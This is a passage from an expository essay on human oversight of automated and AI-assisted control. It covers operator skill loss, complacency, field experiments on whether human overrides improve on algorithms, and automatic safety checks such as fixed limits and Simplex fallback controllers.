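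Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-judged actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots, waits for the reading, corrects and overshoots the other way. After years of watching a screen, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. She will also have to take over when something is already wrong, which is harder than the routine control she used to do.

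An operator needs knowledge as well as manual skill. People learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and they recall best what they use often. Bainbridge pointed out that the first generation of supervisors had learned by running plants manually, and that their successors would not have that experience.

An operator needs time to understand the current state of the plant. Bainbridge described operators of manually controlled plants who came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who takes over because of an alarm does not have that time.

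Monitoring is also difficult because, as laboratory studies have shown, even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Plants therefore install alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail.

A good controller can hide a developing fault. Suppose a pump that should deliver 300 cubic metres an hour is wearing out. The PID controller opens the valve further to compensate, and the flow meter reads 300 for months. The flow starts to fall only when the valve is fully open. An operator who watches the flow and not the valve position gets no warning before then.

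Checking is hardest when a company installed the machine because it decides better than the operator. If the machine weighs more variables than she can, and does so faster, she can't check a decision by repeating the calculation and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. A learned policy makes this problem worse than it was in 1983, because she has little but experience to judge it by, and she gains less experience the longer it runs the plant.

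Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

Later evidence supports her on knowledge more clearly than on manual skill. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand-flying were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation normally does for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. If this carries over to a waterworks, an operator could probably still move a valve by hand after years of automatic control, but might find it much harder to work out tomorrow's pumping schedule or notice that a level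 sensor has stuck.

### When less checking becomes complacency

Automation complacency means checking an automatic system less than its real error rate warrants. To show that an operator is complacent, one has to know how much checking would have been right.

A simple calculation gives an idea. Suppose a check costs k, faults arise λ times an hour, and each undetected fault costs c an hour until someone finds it. If an operator checks every T hours and a check always reveals a fault, she finds it on average T/2 hours late. Her average cost per hour is then:

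k/T + λcT/2

The average hourly cost of checks and undetected faults is lowest when the operator checks every T = √(2k/λc) hours, where k is the cost of a check, λ is the number of faults per hour and c is the hourly loss while a fault goes undetected. If a check costs €2, a fault occurs every 100 hours and the loss is €100 an hour, she should check every two hours. If the machine improves to one fault every 400 hours, she should check every four hours, so a quarter of the faults justifies half as many checks.

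If she is mildly complacent and cuts her checks in proportion to the faults, to one every eight hours, the cost rises from €1.00 to €1.25 an hour. If she checks only once every two days, the cost is about €6 an hour.

Moray and Inagaki (2000) argued in *Attention and complacency* that a missed fault does not prove an operator was complacent, because even an operator who checks at exactly the right rate will miss some faults. To demonstrate complacency, researchers would have to show that she checked less often than the best strategy required, but many experiments had counted only the misses.

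The objection weakens some of the evidence, but experiments still suggest that a machine's steady record and competing work can both draw an operator's attention away from it. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had participants do a tracking task and manage fuel by hand while an automatic system watched engine gauges for them. The system missed some faults. Participants whose system had constant reliability caught far fewer of these misses than those whose system alternated between high and low reliability. Participants monitored the gauges well when that was their only task.

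In their review of this research, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that both experts and novices show it, and that simple practice does not remove it. They also discussed automation bias, in which people overlook a problem because their decision aid did not report it, or follow the aid's wrong advice.

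Control room operators normally have other work competing for their attention. An operator who supervises fifty pumps will check each one less than an operator who supervises one, regardless of how much she trusts the software. If a company responds to a good automatic system by giving her more pumps, she will check each one less, both because she trusts the system and because she has more work.

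### Better on ordinary days, worse after a failure

Bainbridge's argument implies that the more a machine does, the better the plant should run on ordinary days and the worse people should cope when the machine fails. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, which pooled 18 experiments. They compared higher and lower degrees of automation, counting automation as higher if it did more of a task or took over later stages, such as deciding.

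Routine performance improved with more automation, and workload fell while the automation worked. But operators performed worse after a failure and had less situation awareness, which means knowing what the process is doing, why, and what it will do next. These harms were most likely when automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action.

On this evidence, operators who get only a demand forecast and write the schedule themselves should handle a bad forecast better than operators who get a finished schedule, unless the first group has come to enter whatever schedule the forecast implies.

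Professional operators may be less vulnerable than the pooled experiments suggest. Jamieson and Skraaning, who doubt that levels of automation can predict performance, looked for the same trade-off among licensed nuclear operators in a realistic simulator and did not find it (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020). Such studies can recruit only a few crews, so they could miss a moderate effect. But their participants and tasks are closer to those in a real control room than those of most laboratory experiments are, so the result is a serious reason not to assume that the meta-analysis's finding always holds.

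### An AI adviser in a formaldehyde plant

The pasteurisation plants had simple automatic controllers. In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested an AI adviser in a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. Their 48 volunteers were mostly students, many of them on master's courses in chemical engineering. The adviser was available to 25 of the volunteers, and the other 23 worked without it.

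The adviser combined two models. The first used the plant's physical equations and expert knowledge. It compared the readings with those that automatic control should produce, inferred the most likely fault and predicted the next ten minutes in one-minute steps. It then recommended the actions with the best expected result. After one fault, for example, it advised switching a nitrogen valve to manual and setting the flow between 4 and 7 m³/h. The second model, which had learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning), gave a single value, such as 5.6 m³/h, which the system used only if it fell within the first model's range. This was approval before action, since participants decided whether to follow the advice and made the changes themselves.

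Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, described the wider research programme, which had 92 participants in four groups with different displays and procedures. Participants trained for 30 to 45 minutes and then worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes each:

- In scenario 1, the automatic pressure control of a methanol tank failed, and the participant had to set the flow of nitrogen by hand.
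- In scenario 2, the main nitrogen supply failed. The participant had to switch to a backup that started slowly, and reduce the power of a pump until it was running.
- In scenario 3, a cooling system failed in a way that only a worker on site could repair. The participant had to keep the reactor from overheating in the meantime, during a flood of alarms.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues measured reaction time until a participant switched the affected equipment from automatic to manual, and response time until the participant made the correct adjustment. The times come from 21 people in each group.

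| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reaction time without adviser | 276 s | 267 s | 190 s |
| Mean reaction time with adviser | 107 s | 63 s | 117 s |
| Significant difference? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mean response time without adviser | 339 s | 361 s | 788 s |
| Mean response time with adviser | 259 s | 155 s | 680 s |
| Significant difference? | No | Yes | No |

The adviser cut reaction time by about 60% in scenario 1 and about 75% in scenario 2, but participants varied widely. In scenario 1, the standard deviation with the adviser was 131 seconds, more than the mean, so some people must have acted almost at once while others took several minutes.

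Part of the gain came from earlier detection. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) analysed simulator logs for 87 participants and measured reaction times from the start of the fault. The adviser detected faults early and displayed them, while participants without it had to notice the problem themselves or wait for an alarm. The reaction times therefore do not show how much faster people decide once they know something is wrong.

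The scenario 3 results need careful reading because "response time" in the same analysis means the time of the participant's last action before the reactor's temperature shot up. A higher number is therefore better, and a participant who lasted the whole scenario would score 1,080 seconds. If the figures in the table follow this definition, the group with the adviser did slightly worse in the alarm flood, although the difference was not significant.

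In the logs, participants with the adviser had fewer alarms in scenarios 1 and 2 and recovered faster than those who had the same display without it. Their speed did not clearly prevent failures either, since the rate of failed runs did not differ significantly in any scenario. In the alarm flood, the only clear difference was that the group with the adviser acknowledged more alarms. With 21 people in each of these two groups, the comparison could have missed a modest reduction in failures.

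### What happened to their awareness

Mietkiewicz and colleagues measured situation awareness in two ways. After each scenario, participants rated their own awareness in a ten-item questionnaire, and no item differed significantly between the groups. During the scenario, researchers asked three questions, usually in the sixth, eighth and twelfth minutes, and scored each answer from 1 to 5. These scores were significantly lower in the group that had the adviser.

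If the live scores are right, the contrast is worrying because participants understood less without noticing it. An operator in that position has no reason to start checking more. But a lower score on the first two questions would not show lower awareness of the plant, because those questions differed between the groups, according to Amazu and colleagues. Participants without the adviser had to say which alarm they would verify first, and later why an alarm had gone off and what they intended to do. Participants with the adviser had to say what its advice was about, and later whether it was clear what they should do and why.

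The third question, which was the same for everyone, asked what would change in the system after the participant's action, and why. The group with the adviser scored significantly lower on this question and on the first, but the groups did not differ significantly on the second. The evidence for reduced awareness therefore rests mainly on one question out of three.

Timing could also have affected the answers. In scenario 1, participants with the adviser switched to manual after less than two minutes on average, so some of them had probably dealt with the fault well before the first question. They may have had less reason to work out its cause than someone still looking for it.

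Mietkiewicz and colleagues attributed the result to over-reliance on the adviser. They suggested that participants who worked through the ordinary procedures took longer but came to understand the situation better. This explanation is plausible and fits Bainbridge's point that people learn about a process by controlling it, but the experiment did not test it directly.

The claim that the adviser lowers workload is weaker. The abstract reports that it can reduce cognitive workload, but the overall workload index showed no significant difference. Of the index's six components, only frustration fell. *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) later compared physical signs in 41 participants. Those with the adviser had smaller pupils, which the paper interprets as a sign of lower mental load. Heart rate, skin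 temperature and the skin's electrical conductance did not differ significantly. Pupils could also be smaller because participants were thinking less about the plant, so the measure can't show whether the adviser made the work easier or made participants less engaged.

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) reported on the same experimental programme in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, but their abstract contradicts their data. The abstract lists increased situation awareness among the results, while the data show lower awareness with the adviser on both the questionnaire and the live questions. In the introduction, they warn of reduced awareness and over-reliance. The paper also gives the number of participants as 47, although its groups of 23 and 25 add up to 48.

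Abbas and colleagues also found that participants who followed the adviser more closely had higher live awareness scores. Two of the three questions put to these participants were about the advice itself, so anyone who had read it closely would score well. The correlation is therefore weak evidence of how well they understood the plant, and it does little to challenge the idea that reliance lowers awareness.

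Trust in an adviser and reliance on it can differ widely. One participant used the on-screen procedures, did not follow the adviser and failed, yet reported more trust in the adviser than a comparable participant who had followed it. Abbas and colleagues suggested that the participant thought the advice would have led to a better result. Participants rated their trust only after all three scenarios, so their ratings may reflect the outcomes as much as what they believed while deciding.

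More important than any of these, no participant in the experiment had to catch a wrong recommendation. In scenario 2, the adviser first named the wrong fault but corrected itself after about ten seconds, and Abbas and colleagues treated its numerical suggestions as close to ideal. Following good advice without much checking was a reasonable strategy, so the results can't show complacency in the strict sense. They show that people may understand less while following good advice, but not how many would notice bad advice.

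Dratsch and colleagues ran that test with 27 radiologists for *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). The radiologists classified breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Wrong suggestions hurt even the most experienced radiologists, who classified about 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced did worse still, dropping from about 80% to about 20%.

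### From students to control rooms

The formaldehyde experiment differs from a working plant in ways that have opposite effects on checking. Participants met three faults in less than an hour of running time. They knew something would go wrong, and they had nothing else to do.

A supervisory system that proposes one setpoint every five minutes makes 1,920 proposals in a month of 20 eight-hour shifts. If one proposal in 2,000 is badly wrong, an operator who reviews them all sees a bad one about once a month, and she often has other alarms to deal with while reviewing. Experiments in which faults are frequent and participants can give the task their full attention probably underestimate how much checking declines in those conditions.

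The students' inexperience has the opposite effect. They had at most 45 minutes of training, so they had little knowledge to check the advice against. Lee and Moray's model would predict heavy reliance from the students' low self-confidence alone. A professional with ten years at the plant has more reason to trust her own judgement and may notice odd advice that a student would accept. Abbas and colleagues observed that participants who knew the industry better tended to prefer the written procedures, while those with the least experience favoured the adviser. This is only weak evidence, because it comes from a handful of selected participants who rated their own familiarity with the industry.

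None of these experiments lasted long enough for trust to build up over months of good advice. The closest evidence on professionals over such a period is also medical. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced software to point out growths in the bowel. When doctors worked without the software, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before its introduction and in 22.4% in the three months after. The doctors may have come to rely on the software to search for growths, which would be the loss of skill that Bainbridge predicted. But the study was observational, and differences in patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the fall.

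## When do people's changes improve on the machine?

An operator who doubts a machine's forecast, setpoint or order can let it stand or override it, which means replacing it with a value of her own. Checking is useful only if the values operators enter are better than the ones they replace. If they are usually worse, more checking will make the plant run worse.

Ordinary records can't show whether overrides help. People tend to override when something looks odd, and an odd case may turn out badly whoever decides it. The records also contain only one outcome for each decision, because once a manager cancels an order, nobody learns how the goods would have sold. The best evidence comes from field experiments in which a company collects its employees' changes and carries out only some of them. Retailers are well placed to run these experiments, since their algorithms make thousands of similar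 decisions a week.

### Two experiments with spare parts

Car parts are hard to stock because a customer whose car has broken down won't wait for a back order. Demand is also spread so thinly over tens of thousands of parts that stock turns over about once a year. One American retailer built a tool that forecast demand for each part in each store from local car registrations, the weather and past sales. The tool flagged poor sellers for removal from the shelves. According to George Mason University, the company's buyers kept more than half of the products the tool had flagged.

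Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, tested whether the buyers were right. In a 12-month trial covering more than 30,000 products, the retailer followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others. Profit was 5.77% lower in the stores where it followed them.

The average combines very different results for different products. Buyers did worse than the tool on mature and declining products, which made up most of the range. On growth-stage products, those new to the market, their overrides raised profit by more than 23%. A new part has no sales history for the tool to use. While a car is under warranty, dealers replace its parts and buy them directly from the manufacturers, so the retailer's data don't cover this early demand. Buyers can hear about it from their suppliers, and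 interviews with the buyers showed that such conversations happen all the time.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to distrust an algorithm more than its record warrants. Like its opposite, automation complacency, it is hard to prove from a count. Rejecting more than half of a tool's choices shows aversion only if the tool was usually right. Here the tool was often wrong about new products, so rejecting its choices for them was good judgement, but it was right about old products, where the same habit was a mistake.

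*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a later experiment at a spare-parts chain, with the opposite average result. The chain's algorithm managed inventory using a demand forecast, which merchants could change before the algorithm used it. Profit was 4.92% higher on average than under automation alone.

| | 2020 experiment | 2025 experiment |
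|---|---|---|
| What merchants could change | The tool's decision to remove a product | The forecast that the algorithm used |
| Number of products | More than 30,000 | 17,476 |
| Average effect on profit | −5.77% | +4.92% |
| Effect on new products | More than +23% | Higher profit, much smaller forecast errors |
| Effect on older products | Lower profit | Higher profit on the best earners, no clear effect on the rest |

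In their web appendix, Kesavan and colleagues sorted the products into ten equal groups by how much each had earned in the previous year. The two highest-earning groups supplied 97.3% of the net gain in 2025. The merchants' changes reduced profit in three of the lower groups, although the evidence for one of the three is weak. If the chain had accepted changes only for the top three groups, its gain would have been about 7% larger.

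The merchants did not focus on the products where their changes helped, and they seem to have had little idea which products those were. Among established products, they changed the forecast for about 82% of the higher earners and 79% of the lower earners.

### Changing an input or an output

The merchants in 2020 changed the tool's decision, while in 2025 they changed the forecast on which the algorithm based its decision. This difference could matter a good deal, because when someone changes an input such as the forecast, the algorithm still does the rest of the calculation.

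Suppose a supplier tells a merchant that a part is wearing out faster than expected, so she expects demand to rise. If she can raise the forecast from four sales a year to seven, the algorithm still works out whether seven sales justify the shelf space in each store. If she can only keep or drop the part, she has to make that judgement herself for hundreds of stores, and the algorithm is probably better at it.

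Plant operators have the same choice. In the tank example, removing the cancelled batch from the forecast corrects every remaining hour of the plan, but only cutting the output leaves the wrong forecast in place for the next plan.

The point of intervention could plausibly explain why the two results differ, but neither experiment tested this by offering merchants both kinds of change, and there are at least three other possible explanations.

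- **The products.** The tool in 2020 flagged underperformers, so the buyers were mostly defending products that earned little. The gain in 2025 came almost entirely from products that earned a lot.
- **The direction of the changes.** A buyer who disagreed with the tool in 2020 could only keep a product that it wanted to drop. Any general reluctance to let products go therefore pushed every override the same way. Merchants in 2025 could raise or lower a forecast, and their changes nearly cancelled out on average.
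- **Experience.** After the 2020 experiment, Kesavan and Kushwaha planned further trials with the same retailer. If the 2025 chain is that company, both its algorithm and its merchants may have improved in the meantime.

The share of new products can't explain the reversal, because they made up only 3% of the range in 2025 and the merchants also raised profit on established products with high earnings. The direction of people's changes seems to matter at least as much as where they intervene. A plant that lets operators raise a forecast but not lower it could get poor results, even though a forecast is an input.

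Changing the input is also a poor fix when the forecast is right and the fault is in another part of the system. If an optimiser leaves out a real cost, an operator can get a better schedule from it only by entering a demand figure she knows is false.

### How good a change has to be

An operator with information the model lacks can still make its forecast worse. Suppose a model's hourly forecast is always wrong by 20 m³, too high half of the time and too low the other half. An operator moves each forecast by 10 m³ in the direction she thinks is right. The error falls to 10 m³ when she is right and grows to 30 m³ when she is wrong.

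Being right slightly more than half of the time is not enough if large errors do disproportionate harm. Measured by the average squared error, her changes help only if she is right more than 62.5% of the time. Larger changes require better information. If she moves the forecast by 20 m³ instead, she has to be right more than 75% of the time.

Kesavan and colleagues gave the general condition. Let ε be the error in the model's forecast and η the change that a person makes to it. The error after the change is ε + η, and its variance is:

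var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η)

The covariance, cov(ε, η), measures how the change relates to the error. It is negative if the person tends to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. The second term, var(η), is the noise that any changes add, whether or not they are well informed. The variance falls only if:

cov(ε, η) < −½ var(η)

Random changes to forecasts have a covariance of zero, so they only add noise. Changes based on a little real information have a slightly negative covariance, which may still not be enough to offset the noise.

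The merchants in 2025 passed this test comfortably. Their changes had a variance of 2,361, so the covariance had to be below about −1,181, and it was −2,065. The changes reduced the variance of the forecast error by 1,768. The average change was only 0.32, compared with a standard deviation of about 49, so the merchants must have known something about individual products and weren't simply correcting a model that always forecast too low.

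The merchants knew most about the new products, and their changes improved those forecasts the most. For growth-stage products, the average squared error was 5.98 with the algorithm's forecast and 2.35 when merchants could change it. For established products, the error hardly changed, from 2.26 to 2.25.

A more accurate forecast doesn't always bring more profit. The merchants' changes did more for profit on products from large suppliers than on products from small ones, although accuracy did not improve significantly for either group. This can happen because a forecast affects profit only when it changes a decision. If a store stocks any part it expects to sell at least once a year, raising a forecast from 4.0 to 5.0 doesn't change that decision, but raising one from 0.9 to 1.1 puts the part on the shelf. Similarly, a waterworks that scored its operators only on forecast accuracy would not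 learn whether their changes kept the tank from overflowing.

### What the model leaves out

If people add value through what they know, they should help most where the model has the least information. The evidence seems contradictory at first. In *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023) report a field experiment with machine-learned demand forecasts for about 1,888 retail products. They compared automation with two arrangements that involve people, adjustable automation and augmentation. Human intervention improved accuracy most when the forecast horizon was long and uncertainty was low, and it was least likely to help when the horizon was short and uncertainty was high.

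*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research on another large retailer's data, gives nearly the opposite advice on uncertainty. In that research, managers improved forecasts by selectively overriding the model when historical data were limited or uncertainty was high.

The two studies may disagree because "uncertainty" covers two different situations. Nobody knows whether it will rain next Tuesday, so a manager who changes the forecast of umbrella demand adds only noise. A model's forecast of demand for a new car part is uncertain because the model has no data, but a supplier may know the demand quite well. On this reading, people improve uncertain forecasts when they have information the model lacks. Neither study tested this explanation, and differences between the products or the models could also account for the disagreement.

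The finding on forecast horizons fits what operators can do in practice. They have time to call a factory about tomorrow's batch, but a forecast for the next five minutes depends on meter readings that the model already has.

A system can forecast accurately but leave out a cost. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (Van Donselaar and colleagues, 2010) analysed orders for 19,417 combinations of item and store at five supermarkets. An automatic system recommended each order, and store managers consistently moved orders from busy days to quieter ones. The system left out the labour needed to unpack goods and fill shelves, which the managers had to organise, and the extra sales that come from fuller shelves.

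The researchers concluded that the managers were improving on the system, then built a method that learned from their behaviour and adjusted the recommended orders automatically. The managers had accounted for something the system had missed, and the method did so more consistently, spreading the work more evenly than they had, with a similar amount of stock. The study was not a randomised experiment, so its evidence that the managers' changes were beneficial is weaker than that from the spare-parts trials.

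Managers can also move orders for worse reasons. In *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment on another automatic ordering system, store managers constantly postponed orders that the system recommended and rushed to order when it recommended none. The researchers treated this as non-compliance that may stem from behavioural biases. A log of changed order dates looks much the same in both cases, so a company has to find out why its managers move orders before it can decide whether to stop them.

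Motives can also lead well-informed people to make bad changes. The research summarised in *Introducing Human Discretion* found that overrides did harm when stakeholders put pressure on managers or when incentives were misaligned. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* recommends limiting the influence of people whose preferences conflict with the organisation's aims. In a plant, a production manager with an output bonus might press the control room to raise a forecast even though nobody thinks it is too low.

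### Letting software choose between overrides

A company could try to predict which overrides will help and which will do harm. Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, tested this on its prices. An algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country, and managers who specialise in one part of the range can replace it with a deeper one. The managers may know about a fashion trend that doesn't yet show in the sales data. But they set the same discount in every country, which ignores differences between markets that the algorithm takes into account.

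Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, described two experiments. Each time a manager overrode the algorithm's price, software compared the profit margins it predicted at the two prices. The first experiment covered 32,000 products in 12 countries and included only overrides that scored badly in this comparison. Blocking them raised profit significantly, and the worst-scoring overrides did the most harm.

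The second experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries, with no such selection. Blocking every override reduced revenue and had no significant effect on profit. But overrides with good scores did raise profit, so the company would have lost those gains by removing its managers altogether. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando, but the results they reported did not consistently favour either people or the algorithm.

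Screening overrides this way in a control room would be risky. The software scores overrides using the company's own predictions, so it will tend to give a low score to one based on something those predictions leave out. If the forecast still includes the factory's batch, the software will rate the operator's cut in output as a mistake. Blocking such overrides would work well in ordinary weeks but would stop the operator when the model was most wrong. Zalando could accept this risk because a badly priced pair of boots costs little.

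### Grid operators who adjust the forecast

Electricity grids are a case closer to physical production. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid, uses software that chooses which power stations will run based on a forecast of load (electricity demand). The software repeats this choice at several points, including an hour ahead, every 15 minutes and every five minutes. Operators can raise or lower the load forecast before the software uses it, so they are changing an input.

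Operators change the forecast by a lot. CAISO's market monitors reported in the *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026) that operators added an average of about 1,400 MW to the 15-minute forecast for the hour from 6 to 7 p.m. The largest average evening adjustment in 2023 and 2024 was about 400 MW higher. Morning adjustments rose from a maximum of about 70 MW in 2024 to around 770 MW in 2025.

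CAISO's *Q4 2025 Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026) calls the size and frequency of its operators' 15-minute adjustments an outlier among the areas that share its real-time market. In that quarter, the evening adjustment reached just over 1,000 MW, about 3% of the highest load in CAISO's area.

The operators had another reason to raise the forecast besides thinking it was too low. For the same evening hour, they added only about 430 MW to the five-minute forecast. Forecasts improve as the hour approaches, which could explain part of the gap. But CAISO says the adjustments are also meant to have spare generation ready to increase its output quickly. This matters most in the evening, when solar output disappears while people are coming home. Raising the demand forecast is an indirect way to get that reserve.

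The software buys power for the inflated load, which helps make prices higher in the 15-minute market than in the five-minute market during those hours. The monitors don't estimate the shortages that the spare capacity may have prevented, so we can't tell from their evidence whether the operators added too much. An operator who would be blamed for a blackout but not for a high price has a reason to err on the high side. That may also be right for customers, as in the earlier calculation, where a shortage cost four times as much as a surplus.

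Some of the largest adjustments were responses to unusual events. Midday increases of 2,500 MW or more occurred mainly on 14 and 15 March 2025, when solar generation was unusually low and some plants did not follow their schedules. Most of the extreme evening values came during a record heatwave in late May. In these conditions, an operator might have information that the model lacked, whereas the average of 1,400 MW reflects what operators did on ordinary evenings.

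CAISO has since tried to eliminate most of the routine adjustments. At its *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (2026) in January, it called them a "ubiquitous practice" and described a pilot, begun in late December, to address their root causes. By April, CAISO had reported that the average adjustment in peak hours fell to 50 MW in January and February, from 1,400 MW in the same months of 2025. Operators had adjusted the hour-ahead forecast only about 1% of the time. Planned power flows in the 15-minute and five-minute markets also matched more closely.

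The pilot shows that operators could stop making most of their changes, at least in winter, but not that the changes had been useless. It had no control group, and CAISO described the market that winter as relatively quiet, despite a storm in January. A summer heatwave with a steep evening ramp would be a harder test.

Operators also add a margin a day ahead, when CAISO makes sure that enough power stations will be available. This adjustment averaged 656 MW an hour in 2024 and 370 MW in 2025. The monitors reported no hours in 2025 when the process failed to find enough supply, compared with nine in 2024, but this is only mildly reassuring because a smaller margin is easier to meet. According to the monitors' June 2026 slides, operators aimed to cover the 97.5th percentile of uncertainty with these adjustments on just 4% of days.

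In both CAISO's evening adjustments and the supermarket managers' reordering, people made a similar change day after day because the software left something out. Engineers can often build such a change into the software, as a required reserve or a handling cost, so that it happens automatically. Operators then have more time for changes that can't be predicted from the time of day.

### Information, time and feedback

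The field studies suggest three conditions under which a person's changes are likely to help.

To improve on the machine, a person needs information that the model lacks. Experience of the process is not enough if the model has learned the same patterns from the same data, which is probably why the buyers in 2020 did badly on mature products. The information might come from a customer's phone call, a supplier's warning or notice of a street festival. It can also be knowledge of a cost that the optimiser leaves out, until engineers add it.

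The operator needs time to use that information. The 24 merchants in the 2025 experiment had about 730 products each. At two minutes per product, a merchant would need about 24 hours to review them all. In the same time, she could spend ten minutes on each product in the top fifth by earnings, which accounted for nearly all of the gain. At Zalando, a second group of managers approves the proposed discounts in batches that can contain thousands of products, so they check only whether the overall level is acceptable. An operator who has to approve ten setpoints a minute can do little more than check whether they look acceptable overall.

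An operator also needs feedback on her past overrides to learn which kinds help. Feedback is much easier to get for inputs, such as forecasts, than for outputs, such as setpoints. A meter reading shows whether her forecast or the model's was closer, but the plant never runs at a setpoint she rejected, so engineers have to estimate the result with a simulation. A waterworks gets feedback sooner than a parts retailer, because it can check a demand forecast the next day, while a part may sell only once a year.

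Few organisations seem to have used such feedback well. *Against Your Better Judgment?*, an older study based on a survey of 149 forecasters and four case studies, concluded that many would forecast more accurately if they limited their adjustments. The problem seems to persist, since the merchants in 2025 changed about four out of five forecasts whether or not the changes helped.

These conditions come from studies that measured profit, prices or forecast accuracy, mostly in shops. We can learn little from such averages about rare, dangerous errors. Suppose an operator's overrides cost a waterworks €20 a day in wasted electricity, but once every three years, on average, one of them prevents an overflow that would cost €50,000. Over three years, the overrides cost about €22,000 and save €50,000. In a 12-month trial like the one in 2020, there is about a 72% chance that the overrides would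 prevent no overflow, and the operator would then appear to lose money.

Catching a gross error may not require special information. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca recall an algorithm that tracked competitors' prices and raised a textbook's price to $23 million, and another failure that priced thousands of products at £0.01 and cost small vendors up to £100,000. Anyone who had looked at those prices in time would have known they were wrong. Fixed upper and lower limits would have caught them too, without human review. Zalando's algorithm, for example, caps discounts and week-to-week price changes.

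## Which checks can equipment make without a person?

Engineers can put several kinds of automatic check between a learned model and a valve, from a pair of fixed limits that can catch an absurd setpoint to a program that plans hours ahead. These checks also work on controllers that are too fast for human review.

Training the model to respect the limits is not enough by itself. According to *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), the standard methods mostly keep a fully trained model within its limits on average. Process plants typically need the limits to hold at every step, including while the model is still learning, because a tank whose level is safe on average can still overflow.

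### Fixed limits

The simplest check compares the model's output with a minimum and a maximum that engineers set in advance. If the output is outside this range, the controller uses the nearest limit or ignores the output. A rate limit applies the same check to the change since the last output, so a single erratic value can't slam a valve shut.

*Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control for Residential HVAC* (2025) describes a home with learned heating control in which software blocked every setpoint below 17°C, whatever the policy's output. The researchers applied the same limit to the model predictive controller they compared with the policy.

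ENEOS Materials, a Japanese chemicals company, put rule-based limits around a learned policy that controls a distillation tower. It also kept the plant's existing alarms and interlocks, fixed rules that block dangerous actions. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," a manager said in Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. Yokogawa, ENEOS's partner in the project, sponsored the article.

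A fixed limit on the output needs no process model or sensor, so little can go wrong with it. But the same output can be safe in one state and dangerous in another. In the earlier tank example, 150 m³/h is the right output before a peak, yet it makes a nearly full tank overflow within half an hour. A limit low enough to prevent the overflow would also prevent the tank from filling before a real peak.

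The adviser in the simulated formaldehyde plant used limits that changed with the state of the process. Its explicit model used a standard gas law to predict the pressure in the methanol tank for several ranges of nitrogen flow. In Mietkiewicz and colleagues' example, the adviser accepted the learned value of 5.6 m³/h because the explicit model recommended 4 to 7. If the learned value had been 8, the adviser would have discarded it and shown the operator the range instead.

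This rule checks only whether two models agree. The range is the one that the explicit model rates best, so a value outside it could be harmless. A value inside it could also be wrong. In the scenario where the adviser named the wrong fault for ten seconds, any range it gave then would have been based on that diagnosis, and the rule would have accepted a learned value within the range.

### A fallback controller and a rule for switching

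When a check rejects the model's output, a simpler, well-understood fallback controller takes over. At the Dutch waterworks, the old level-based control was the fallback.

A plant can switch to the fallback when the model's output is missing, late or outside fixed limits. It should switch before the process itself crosses a limit, because the process takes time to respond. The Simplex architecture is a method for switching early enough. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes it as an already 20-year-old software architecture for process control.

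Simplex combines an unverified advanced controller, such as a learned policy, with a verified fallback controller. A verified decision module chooses which one controls the plant. Engineers can then replace or retrain the learned policy without proving again that the plant is safe.

The fallback only has to keep the process safe, not run it well. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of an automatic system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. Its fallback is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up, even though this would be a poor way to fly a normal route.

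The decision module must check whether the fallback can still succeed. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies every limit, and recoverable if the fallback can keep the process within the limits from then on. Suppose the tank holds 190 m³, its limit is 200 m³, demand is 100 m³/h and output is 150 m³/h. This state is admissible but not recoverable, because the plant can cut output by only 30 m³/h in the next hour, to 120 m³/h, and the tank would reach 210 m³.

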